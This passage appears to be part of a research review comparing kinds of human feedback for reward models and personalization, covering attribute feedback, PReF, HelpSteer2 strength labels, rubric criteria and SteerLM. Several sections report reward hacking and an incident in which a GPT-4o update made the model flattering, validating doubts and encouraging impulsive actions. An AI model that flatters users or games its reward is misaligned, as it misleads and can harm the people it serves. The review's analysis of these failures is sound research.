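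The results on effort are harder to interpret. Compared with people who only chose mushrooms, those who judged each feature separately found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), felt more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). The group that also wrote descriptions didn't differ significantly from those who only chose on any of these measures (p = 0.43, 0.19 and 0.41). Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than judging all of them. But the group that wrote descriptions had to judge all of them too, so it is odd that this group didn't also differ significantly. With 12 people per group, the pattern could easily be due to who happened to be in each group, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that writing descriptions adds no effort.

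### Reasons as labels

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasons help when the learner uses them less directly. Their data came from 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road robot. For each one, a person picked the better clip and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

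The reward network had to predict both the choice and the reasons. Both predictions depended on the same hidden layer, which had to represent whatever reasons people gave, and the reasons affected the reward only through that layer. Nayak and colleagues also tried regularization, a standard technique that here penalized rewards that were large or that jumped from one moment to the next. Regularization requires no extra answers from people.

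They then trained the robot on a mixture of its ordinary task reward and the learned reward, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three annotators compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which method had produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Reached goal (0.1) | Annotators' preference (0.1) | Reached goal (0.2) | Annotators' preference (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
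| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularization | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularization | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Training on choices and reasons worked much better than training on choices alone. But regularization without reasons did at least as well on both measures, and adding reasons to regularization made no consistent difference. The reasons may have helped mainly by keeping a network with little data from learning something erratic, which almost any sensible extra task might do. Training on reasons shuffled between comparisons would test this, because shuffled reasons are meaningless but still give the network something extra to predict.

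The distance kept from obstacles is a possible exception. Adding reasons to the regularized model raised it from 1.80 to 1.99 at the lower weight and from 2.05 to 2.18 at the higher one. "Safe clearance" was one of the reasons people could tick, so an effect on this measure makes sense, but the difference at the lower weight is well within the variation between runs.

### Whether people mean the same thing

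In image search, attribute feedback worked better with some words than with others. *WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2012) let people refine a search with statements such as "more formal than this shoe". Such a statement divides the collection at that shoe's formality score, and the system ranks images by how many statements they satisfy. The alternative was to mark images as similar or dissimilar to the target.

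Kovashka and colleagues ran 16 searches in each of three collections, with eight human answers per search. Attribute feedback gave better rankings for shoes and faces. For outdoor scenes, the two kinds of feedback did about equally well, although attribute feedback had done clearly better when a program supplied the answers. They suggest that people had trouble with the scene attributes because the "amount of perspective" in a landscape is less intuitive than the shininess of a shoe. This problem couldn't arise with the program, which took its answers from the system's own attribute scores.

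When people rated how much of an attribute a single image showed, on a scale from 1 to 3, the majority view in one half of the group differed from the majority view in the other half 22% of the time. When people instead said which of two images showed more of the attribute, or that they were equal, the two halves differed 17% of the time. This supports the idea that relative judgments are more reliable than absolute ones, but the improvement is modest, and the remaining disagreement is what was left after majority voting had removed some of the individual differences.

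An ordinary user would probably give noisier feedback than the search system received. The researchers took the majority answer from up to five workers per question and used the answers that workers had marked as most obvious. The workers could also see the target image, whereas a shopper has only a rough idea of the right shoe. The thesis *Interactive image search with attributes* describes misunderstandings as noise on the channel between user and system, which slows the search even when the form of feedback is powerful.

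Disagreement between people matters less if each person is consistent, because a system could learn what "formal" means to a particular user. None of these studies reports how often people gave the same answer when asked the same question again, so they provide little evidence about whether that would work.

### Who chooses the attribute

A system can suggest corrections so that people don't have to think of their own. Recommender systems have done this for years, including with the dynamic critiques of Reilly and colleagues, which combine changes to several features. Chen and Pu, in *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, compared a shopping system that proposed critiques with one in which people made their own. When people made their own critiques, their decisions were more accurate and took less mental effort, and they were more confident in their choices and more inclined to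 buy.

This supports letting people decide what to mention, as Yang and colleagues did. Asking people only about the attribute the system is most uncertain about may in theory yield more information per answer, but they may not care about that attribute. The two approaches can be combined, and a later survey by Chen and Pu (2012) reports that people made more confident decisions with systems that supported both kinds of critique.

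Critiques also seem to help people make trade-offs, such as accepting a higher price for something better. In a user study described by Pu, Faltings and Chen (2005), people made trade-offs more efficiently, and with considerably fewer errors, when they critiqued examples than when they worked through a ranked list. Shoppers have an easier job than people who teach robots, though, because they can stop at the first item they like, while a robot's reward model has to be right about situations the teacher never saw.

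The robot and driving studies also asked each person for only 20 to 40 answers, and few people get bored or careless that quickly. The studies therefore can't show whether people would still give thoughtful corrections after several hundred answers or start repeating a few favorite words.

People can also give richer feedback without naming any attributes. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a 2025 experiment in which people taught simulated figures to walk or do backflips. An interactive display let them explore all of the available behaviors and express preferences over whole groups of them. The figures performed up to 60% better than when people compared two behaviors at a time. Participants found the display more efficient but harder to use. Although the experiment had few participants,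 the result suggests that better ways of comparing behaviors might provide some of the advantage people get from using words.

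## Recovering personal weights from plain comparisons

A chatbot can act on "less formal" because it learned what formality is in training. A learner that receives only preference pairs can gain similar prior knowledge from other people's choices. It first learns the main ways in which tastes differ across many users, and then needs only a few choices from a new user to estimate that person's tastes. This is the strongest alternative to attribute feedback, because it could be just as quick and users never have to put their preferences into words.

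### Learning the axes from other users

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind for language models, called PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. It models each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base functions, or axes, and predicts choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. All users share the same axes, which nobody specifies for the system, and only the weights differ from user to user.

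Training starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A cell contains 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. If a few axes explain most of the disagreement between users, two much smaller tables can roughly reproduce the large one. One lists each user's weights, and the other lists how far apart the two responses in each pair are on each axis. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a table into smaller ones, gives a first estimate of both. A neural network then learns to score responses on each axis from their text, so it can handle new responses. During this training, the system keeps adjusting the weights to fit the users' choices.

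This requires many users to judge the same pairs, which is rare in public data sets, so Shenfeld and colleagues relied mostly on language models to simulate users.

For a new user, the axis scores stay fixed and the system estimates only the weights. It also picks the questions. Write d for the list of differences between two responses, one for each axis. Over all the pairs that the user has judged so far, the system adds up

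H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) ddᵀ

where p is the predicted probability of the choice, I is the identity matrix and β is a constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d), and the system shows the pair with the highest value.

Suppose the two axes are formality and conciseness, and β is 1. A user has judged four pairs that differed by 2 units in formality and not at all in conciseness, and has split the choices evenly, so each p is 0.5. Each pair adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the formality entry of H, which rises from 1 to 5. The conciseness entry stays at 1. A new pair that differs by one unit in formality has an uncertainty of √(1/5), or about 0.45, while a pair that differs by one unit in conciseness has an uncertainty of 1. The system therefore shows the user a pair that differs in conciseness next. In simulation, 15 questions chosen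 this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

### Fifteen choices from real people

OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated 84 users in the main experiments. Each user preferred two traits, such as formal and concise, from a list of seven attributes with two directions each. Personalized responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 choices from a new simulated user, 83% after 10, and 85% after 20.

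Volunteers saw 30 prompts with two responses each and picked the response they preferred. The system learned from the first 15 choices and used the other 15 as a test, without telling the volunteers. In the test, personalized responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The paper gives the number of volunteers as 28 in the main text and 25 in an appendix. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Some preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

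Part of the 67% may not reflect personal taste, because each personalized response was a revision of the default response, and people may prefer revised responses in general. Showing volunteers revisions chosen for somebody else would have tested this.

The method also depends on named attributes more than it appears to. GPT-4o wrote the candidate revisions under instructions to be, for example, "formal and concise", and the system used the learned reward to pick one of them. The axes came from simulated users whose tastes were drawn from the same list of seven attributes. Shenfeld and colleagues could have shown volunteers the list and asked them to pick two traits, which would have taken less than a minute. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the 15 choices gave the system more information than the names of two traits would have.

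PReF was compared with written instructions on PRISM, a data set covering about 1,500 people from many countries who had each described how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat non-personalized ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses did so 76.7% of the time after 5 choices and 80.2% after 10. But a language model playing each person both made those choices and judged the results, so PReF could have learned that judge's habits. The instructions lacked this advantage because people wrote them without any exposure to the judge.

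### Why the axes have no names

PReF's axes are hard to interpret because many different sets of axes predict exactly the same choices. Suppose a user puts a weight of 2 on formality and 1 on conciseness. Now replace the two axes with mixtures of them. The first new axis is formality plus conciseness, and the second is formality minus conciseness. If the weights change to 1.5 and 0.5, every prediction stays the same:

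| | Formality and conciseness | Mixed axes |
|---|---|---|
| User's weights | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Differences in pair 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Reward difference in pair 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Differences in pair 2 | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Reward difference in pair 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2.25 − 0.25 = 2 |

Both versions give the first response a 73% chance of winning in pair 1 and an 88% chance in pair 2. More generally, multiplying the axis scores by any invertible matrix R (one that another matrix can undo) and the weights by the transpose of R⁻¹ leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. Collecting more choices therefore can't distinguish the versions.

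Shenfeld and colleagues penalize large weights during training, which limits how far the axes can stretch or shrink. The axes can still rotate, because rotation doesn't change the overall size of the weights.

This doesn't matter if the system only has to pick good responses, but it does when the user wants to correct a mistake. Suppose the user's true weight on formality is 1 and the system has estimated it as 2. On the named axes, the user can fix this by changing one number. On the mixed axes, the weights have to change from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), and a user who sees "axis 1: 1.5" can't tell that anything is wrong. The user can only answer more questions and hope that the estimate improves. The system in *From Weights to Words*, which asks people to confirm each inference in plain language, would have nothing to display. An unnamed axis could also reward flattery without the user finding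 out.

Engineers can try to name the attributes afterward. Shenfeld and colleagues found the directions along which responses varied most, then asked GPT-4 to label each direction based on the responses at its two ends. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which match attributes on the original list. That is encouraging, but real people's tastes may not come from a list of seven attributes. A label also describes only the two ends of a direction, so moving toward "formal" may change other attributes too.

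### Estimating weights from very few choices

PReF produces a single best estimate for each user, which doesn't show whether a new user's three choices reflect clear tastes or near-random answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each user as a probability distribution over possible positions, which is wider when the user's choices are few or inconsistent. Each base function also has a distribution, and the user's weight on that function is larger when the two distributions are more alike. The base functions' distributions are shared across users and carry patterns from the whole population, which helps when a user has made few choices.

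On a benchmark with very diverse simulated users, this method predicted new users' choices with 95.1% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for a single reward model for everyone and 81.1% for PReF. PReF had scored 94.4% on users from its training data, so its axes were probably good and its errors came from estimating where new users fell on them. The benchmark supplied a fixed set of choices for each user, so PReF could not pick its own questions. The gains on PRISM were much smaller. Most methods were right about 60% of the time, and the new method never beat the best rival by more than 1.9 percentage points in a test with one to nine choices per user.

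The two studies also disagree about PAL, a method that gives each user a target point instead of a set of weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found it far worse than PReF, while Lee and colleagues found it better at predicting new users' choices. These results don't settle whether a target point or a set of weights describes people better.

### Keeping the names and inferring the weights

Engineers can avoid the naming problem by fixing the axes in advance and using choices only to estimate the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging. The method uses a set of expert models, each trained to specialize in one named quality. For stories, the 16 qualities include imagery, dialogue quality and reading grade. A user's choices then determine a probability distribution over the weights. The system averages the experts'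 parameters, using the mean of that distribution as the mixing proportions.

The weights are readable, so a user could object to one they disagree with. After 500 choices by a simulated literary magazine editor, the system put more weight on imagery, elegant prose and showing rather than telling. For a simulated children's librarian, it favored coherence and plain writing.

With 100 choices per simulated user, the personalized models beat an equal mixture of the experts in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. The only human evidence comes from one of the paper's authors, who judged captions while following two assigned descriptions.

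The distribution also gives an interval for each weight. In simulations, 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. (These intervals were for the weights divided by a number that reflects how consistent the choices are.) But 10 choices don't determine the weights precisely. Intervals based on no choices contained the true value 89.8% and 89.9% of the time, and were slightly narrower. The simulation drew the true weights from the same starting distribution that the method assumed, so the method was well calibrated before it used any choices. When Shen and colleagues made the assumed distribution twice as concentrated, the share of intervals containing the true weight fell to between 71% and 77%.

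The paper's mathematics shows why 10 choices reveal so little about the weights. The radiology task has 29 weights that add up to 1, so they can vary in 28 independent directions. Ten choices can provide direct information about at most 10 of those directions. Several of the 29 qualities also overlap heavily, so choices can hardly separate them despite their separate names. Four of them, for example, are versions of BLEU, a measure of shared wording with a reference text.

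With 100 choices, a simpler estimate produced outputs that won most comparisons against those from Bayesian Pairwise Merging's readable weights on all three tasks. The simpler estimate picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Its weights varied more from one sample of choices to another.

In one of the methods that Shen and colleagues compared with Bayesian Pairwise Merging, a language model reads the user's choices, writes down the principles that seem to explain them, and adds those principles to the prompt. With 100 choices, Bayesian Pairwise Merging beat this method 74.4% of the time on radiology summaries, but only 48.2% on captions and 44.0% on stories. So for captions and stories, users could have had a plain-language account of their tastes without getting worse results.

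### Checking learned preferences against attributes

Engineers can check which qualities people favor in a robot's movements by comparing people's choices with measurements of those movements. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human choices on each of several tasks, such as opening a door, and used them to teach a robot a new task without further human feedback. Their network turns each pair of movements into a point in a learned space. They drew an axis between the pairs in which people preferred the first movement and those in which people preferred the second. They tested whether position along this axis tracked differences in three attributes: how much closer the gripper got to the object, how straight its path was, and how smoothly it moved.

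All three correlations were positive. The correlation was strongest for progress toward the object and weakest for smoothness, and the pattern held when the earlier choices came from a different robot. People therefore rewarded progress more consistently than smoothness. But a competent robot tends to do well on all three attributes anyway, and a single axis that tracks all three can't control them separately, so an owner couldn't ask for smoother movement at the same speed. Wang and colleagues suggest adding descriptions of behavior during training, which might make the space easier to control.

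A steerable pluralistic model instead starts with a profile of named attributes to match. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a profile might specify high correctness, medium complexity and low verbosity. A language model scores each available response on each attribute, using five similar examples as a guide, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the profile. The scores don't depend on the profile, so the system can reuse them when the profile changes.

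On pairs of chatbot responses that people had rated on five attributes, a model with 3 billion parameters picked the response closer to a given profile 59.0% of the time, and one with 70 billion did so 68.4% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. Putting the profile in the prompt and letting the larger model choose directly gave 57.2%. The profiles combined attribute levels at random, so many were unnatural and could call for an answer that was correct but incoherent. Adams and colleagues ran no user study, so the results don't show whether people can write a profile they will be happy with. The user can read and edit every number but has to supply them all, which is the reverse of PReF's weakness.

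### Separating the head start from the feedback

PReF needed about 25 times fewer choices than a reward model trained from scratch for one user, which took more than 500 choices to reach full performance. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, attribute feedback needed 23 to 57 times fewer answers than a preference learner that also started from scratch. The tasks and measures are too different to compare the results directly, but PReF achieved a gain of roughly the same size using only comparisons. This suggests that much of the advantage in both studies came from the earlier training phase that both methods have.

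PReF also requires labeled data for that phase, as Guan and colleagues' method required labeled clips. PReF's 84 simulated users made 100 judgments each, 8,400 in total, although Shenfeld and colleagues held some back for testing.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a robot that started with a trained reward model sometimes outperformed one that learned the new task from error-free preference labels, which they attribute partly to that starting model. Without it, the robot learned more slowly at first but later caught up on several tasks. That recovery would not appear in studies that stop after a few dozen answers.

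A fairer baseline for PReF is a single reward model trained on the same users' choices, because it lacks only the personal weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF beat this baseline even with fewer than 10 choices. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the result was the opposite for new users, so the benefit of personal weights depends on how well a system estimates them.

Shen and colleagues made the closest comparison of written descriptions and choices over the same qualities. A language model read a description of each simulated user and divided 100 points among the named qualities, and the system mixed the experts in those proportions. A mixture based on 100 choices beat this one in 59.6% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 72.0% for captions and 58.9% for stories. With 500 choices, it won 81.9%, 76.2% and 72.4%.

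This is evidence in favor of choices, since both methods used the same experts, but it doesn't test attribute feedback. The description came before any output, and the simulated user never got to read a story and say "less ornate". The language model also had to guess exact proportions from a paragraph about taste, while "less ornate" requires only a direction. Writing one paragraph also takes far less effort than making 100 choices.

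A direct test could also use the same experts. One group of people would ask for more or less of a named quality after each story, and another would spend the same amount of time choosing between stories the system selected as informative.

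## Reward models trained on ratings, preference strengths and reasons

Kinds of feedback are easiest to compare when people have given each kind on the same outputs. For about 10,000 prompts, annotators working for NVIDIA rated two chatbot answers on five named attributes, said which was better and by how much, and wrote down why. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the accuracy of reward models trained on each kind of label.

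*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings in which at least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These scores record levels rather than requested changes, so a verbosity of 3 doesn't show whether the annotator wanted a shorter answer. The annotators then compared two answers and marked one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

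People often disagreed about these preferences. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes disagreements by the square of their size. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The raw preferences scored 0.489. The researchers kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs with no clear overall winner raised it to 0.878.

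Discarding disagreements necessarily raises agreement, so 0.489 better reflects how consistently people judge direction and strength. But the filtering did improve the training data. Without the filter that removed widely spread judgments, the accuracy of one of the best reward models fell from 93.7% to 92.7%.

Raters agreed less on some named attributes than on overall quality. After similar filtering, agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. The coherence figure may understate agreement, because most answers scored near the top of the scale and kappa tends to be low when scores vary little.

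### What the strength label changes

Write Δ for the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other one, and m for the strength of the preference, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). The function σ turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The four losses are

regression = sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

regular Bradley-Terry = −log σ(Δ)

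margin Bradley-Terry = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled Bradley-Terry = −m log σ(Δ)

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a 3 and the other a 2, so Δ is 1. People who called the preferred answer slightly better might have rated the two 3 and 2 for helpfulness, while people who called it much better might have rated them 4 and 1. The last two columns of the table show the losses if the model's scores were swapped, making Δ −1.

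| Loss | Right order, "slightly" | Right order, "much" | Wrong order, "slightly" | Wrong order, "much" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Regular | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 4.02 |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.31 | 3.94 |

The regular loss does not use preference strength. The margin loss uses it to set a target gap between the two scores. The target for a "much better" pair is 3, so a model that scores the better answer higher by only 1 still gets a large penalty. The scaled loss has the same effect as training on a "much better" pair three times. When the gap reaches 3, the scaled loss on that pair is only 0.15, while the margin loss is still 0.69.

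Scaling therefore uses strength to decide how much each pair counts, without setting a target for the difference in scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that this also makes training more robust, because people make more mistakes when one answer is only slightly better. If so, part of the benefit comes from giving less weight to unreliable labels and doesn't require the model to learn how much better one answer is.

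### Accuracy on overall quality

RewardBench, the main test, has 2,985 tasks in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In each task, the reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. All of these reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five attribute ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
| Preference, regular loss | 91.5% |
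| Preference and strength, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Preference and strength, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness rating, then scaled loss | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |
| Preference and written reasons | 88.1% |
| Preference alone, in the format used for reasons | 90.0% |

Extrapolation means moving the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training had already moved them.

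Adding preference strengths raised accuracy by 1.2 points with the scaled loss but did not raise it with the margin loss. These differences are small. With about 3,000 tasks, sampling error is around half a point, and the researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model.

Rating five attributes instead of one didn't help, even though the researchers tuned the attributes' weights to maximize the RewardBench score. One likely reason is that correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so the correctness rating added little. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so it was of little use in judging overall quality.

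Ratings and preferences complemented each other. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A model trained first on helpfulness and then on preferences with the scaled loss beat models trained on either kind of label alone. With the regular loss in the second stage, accuracy was 92.7%, lower than that of the model trained on helpfulness alone.

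Training on the written reasons gave the worst results, but much of the gap comes from how the researchers used them. The model had to write a comparison of the two answers and then give a verdict, instead of scoring each answer separately. When the researchers kept this format and removed the reasons, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.0%, so the reasons themselves probably lowered accuracy by about two points. The researchers also caution that about 6,600 pairs is a small data set for this purpose. Basu and colleagues found that reasons helped when people picked one feature from a short list, which is much easier to learn from than free-form text averaging about 100 words.

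It's also unclear whether the gain from using preference strengths carries over to the chatbot. The researchers used the three preference losses in direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the chatbots scored 52.8 with the regular loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the scaled loss. The confidence intervals extend nearly three points in each direction.

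None of these results measures steerability. A reward model could predict verbosity perfectly without scoring any higher on RewardBench. Researchers can test steerability more directly by using the same ratings to train a chatbot to write at a requested attribute level.

### What an overall label leaves out

The annotators' guidelines include a prompt asking for a list of four actions that increase oxygen emissions, labeled with lowercase letters starting from "d". One answer used capital letters and also claimed that exercise increases oxygen emissions. The guidelines call the other answer "much better". A reward model can't determine from that label alone whether the capitals or the false claim mattered more. A low correctness rating would at least point to the false claim.

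The label also reflects the priorities in the annotation guidelines. These told annotators to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. A user who cares more about clarity than formatting can't change that order, because the data shows only which answer annotators preferred.

The written reasons contain some of the missing information. The researchers used a language model to classify them, and 61.4% discussed correctness, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Training directly on the reasons lowered accuracy, but they could still help engineers understand why a reward model favors certain answers.

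### Longer and more flattering answers

As Chen and colleagues' ratings suggested, a reward model can easily learn to favor longer responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a model that also has to predict verbosity can better separate length from quality. In their data, the correlation between length and helpfulness was 0.08, too weak for length to predict helpfulness well.

Even so, the best chatbot in *HelpSteer2-Preference* wrote longer answers after training against the 94.1% reward model, with the average rising 27%, from 1,729 characters to 2,200. Its score on a benchmark that corrects for length rose from 38.1 to 57.6, so the extra text probably wasn't just padding. But that reward model had learned from helpfulness ratings and preferences, without the verbosity ratings that might have limited length.

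Correcting for length alone may not be enough to prevent reward hacking, in which a chatbot raises its reward without giving better answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length. As they trained a chatbot against it, the quality of the chatbot's answers fell, as scored by a larger reward model used in place of human judges.

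Their own method trains one network to predict both the preferred answer and the attribute ratings. In this experiment, they used ratings only for answers already in the preference data, so the ratings added labels but no new answers. The chatbot's quality kept rising, even when the network's overall score was the only reward. This is good evidence that attribute ratings can improve an overall reward, although they measured quality with another reward model trained on preferences.

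On RewardBench, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0% with 40,000 preference pairs, and from 68.2% to 72.8% with 400,000. These comparisons are less fair because the ratings came with additional answers. A rival method used no attribute ratings and instead regularized the network by training it to generate text. Its best version reached 69.5% and 71.5%, about three quarters of the gain in each case. Regularization was similarly effective in Nayak and colleagues' robot experiment.

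Flattery is harder to detect than length. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

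A thumbs-up is a binary rating of a single answer, so this incident doesn't show that training on preference pairs causes flattery. But neither kind of feedback records the user's reason. A user may click thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it is complimentary. Comparisons might not have exposed the problem either, since OpenAI's usual tests with small groups of users include them alongside thumbs ratings, and the results for this update looked positive.

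Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. It has since said it is adding one. A rating for flattery would have quantified the testers' concern, provided that the raters noticed the flattery. Asking for reasons might not have been enough, because only 1.4% of the written reasons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* mentioned whether an answer matched the user's style or agreed with the user's beliefs. These things may have rarely affected people's choices, or people may not have recognized when they did.

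### Newer evidence on strength

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a reward model can pick the best answer if it ranks answers correctly, even if the distances between its scores are wrong. Strength labels can still help if they make the correct ranking easier to learn. Distances do matter when a model must trade improvements on one prompt against losses on another, as with Whitfill and Slocum's two developers.

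*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of strength labels. It uses a data set in which four people judged each pair of answers and called their preference "slight" or "clear". The method orders comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score differences. It compares each person's "clear" preferences only with that person's own "slight" ones, so people don't have to use the words in the same way.

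Over 30 training runs, using the stated strengths raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points compared with plain Bradley-Terry, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). When Kaufmann and colleagues instead measured strength by how far the four annotators agreed, the gain was 3.0 points, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match plain Bradley-Terry. Strength therefore seems useful, but people's own statements were a poor measure of it. With the agreement method, nobody has to state how strong their preference is, but several people must judge each pair.

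*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds to match score differences to degree words, and adjusts the thresholds during training. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 1, 3 and 5. If the first answer scores 2 points higher than the second, the model predicts "slightly better" with a probability of 46%, "better" with 22% and "much better" with 5%. The remaining 27% covers ties and preferences for the second answer.

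On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Other reward models, with thresholds fitted after training, came within one level in under half of cases. The learned thresholds therefore capture some information about degree, but the predictions are rough.

The effect on choosing the better answer is less clear. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on two data sets, and their main method had the highest average RewardBench accuracy in three of the six combinations. The advantage of scaling over margins is also in doubt, because scaling beat margins in five of the six combinations on RewardBench but in only two on another benchmark, RM-Bench.

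All of the methods in those comparisons used strength labels, so the comparisons can't show whether strength labels work better than plain preferences. The paper also reports 282 RewardBench errors with the new method and 433 with plain Bradley-Terry, which doesn't use strength labels. This is weak evidence because the new method's reported average accuracy of 84.3% would imply roughly 470 errors in 2,985 tasks, not 282.

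In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted between a quarter and all of the labels by one level, and RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. They see this as robustness to errors. The thresholds can compensate for a shift that affects every label equally, but not fully for one that affects only some labels, so the result also suggests that the exact degree of preference matters little for this benchmark.

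A reward model can also produce graded scores without graded labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model on plain preference pairs to give each answer a probability for every rating level.

### Turning reasons into named criteria

Rubric-based reward models judge answers against stated criteria. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built one from human feedback on 40,821 pairs of answers. They had a language model extract criteria from the feedback, each marked yes or no, such as "code readability: no". They kept a criterion only if all the other annotators had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million extracted criteria to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, the majority agreed with 88.9% of the extractions.

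The reward model receives an answer and a criterion, and predicts whether the answer meets it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same prompts and answers. This is the most direct evidence that named labels can work better than plain preferences. It also suggests that the reasons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* might have been more useful as short criteria than as text for the model to imitate. But the labels required more human effort, because up to three people had written 50 to 250 words about each answer, which takes far longer than choosing a winner.

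Users can also supply their own criterion, which they can't do with a Bradley-Terry model. Some other rubric-based models, such as DeepSeek-GRM, generate criteria for each prompt, and users can't replace those criteria.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues used yes-or-no criteria instead of grades. They removed the 13.8% of criteria that an answer met only partially, because "slightly" and "moderately" mean different amounts to different people. They also expected annotators to have trouble separating a concise answer from a very concise one. These are good reasons to avoid grades when many people rate single answers. They apply less when someone asks for a draft to be "slightly shorter", because the draft is a reference point. A yes-or-no criterion can reward a chatbot for being concise, but it can't specify how much shorter the user wants the draft to be.

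## Models conditioned on a requested attribute level

Engineers can also give a model attribute ratings as input. In conditioning, the model trains on answers labeled with their attribute levels, and users can later request the levels they want. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a simpler alternative to RLHF that would let users adjust attributes such as humor without retraining the model.

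### How SteerLM works

SteerLM starts by training a language model to rate answers. The ratings came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of 48,800 conversations in which people had scored each answer on 13 attributes. Dong, Wang and colleagues kept seven of these and converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9. The predictor reads a prompt and an answer, then writes out the ratings as text:

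`quality:8,toxicity:0,humor:3,creativity:2,violence:0,helpfulness:7,not_appropriate:0`

The predictor then labels a much larger collection, including about 349,000 conversations that had no attribute ratings. Its labels also replace the human ratings in the original data, because some people rate more strictly than others, while the predictor applies one standard.

In the third step, the chatbot trains on the labeled answers. Write x for the prompt, v for the string of levels and y for the answer. Training minimizes

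−log P(y | v, x)

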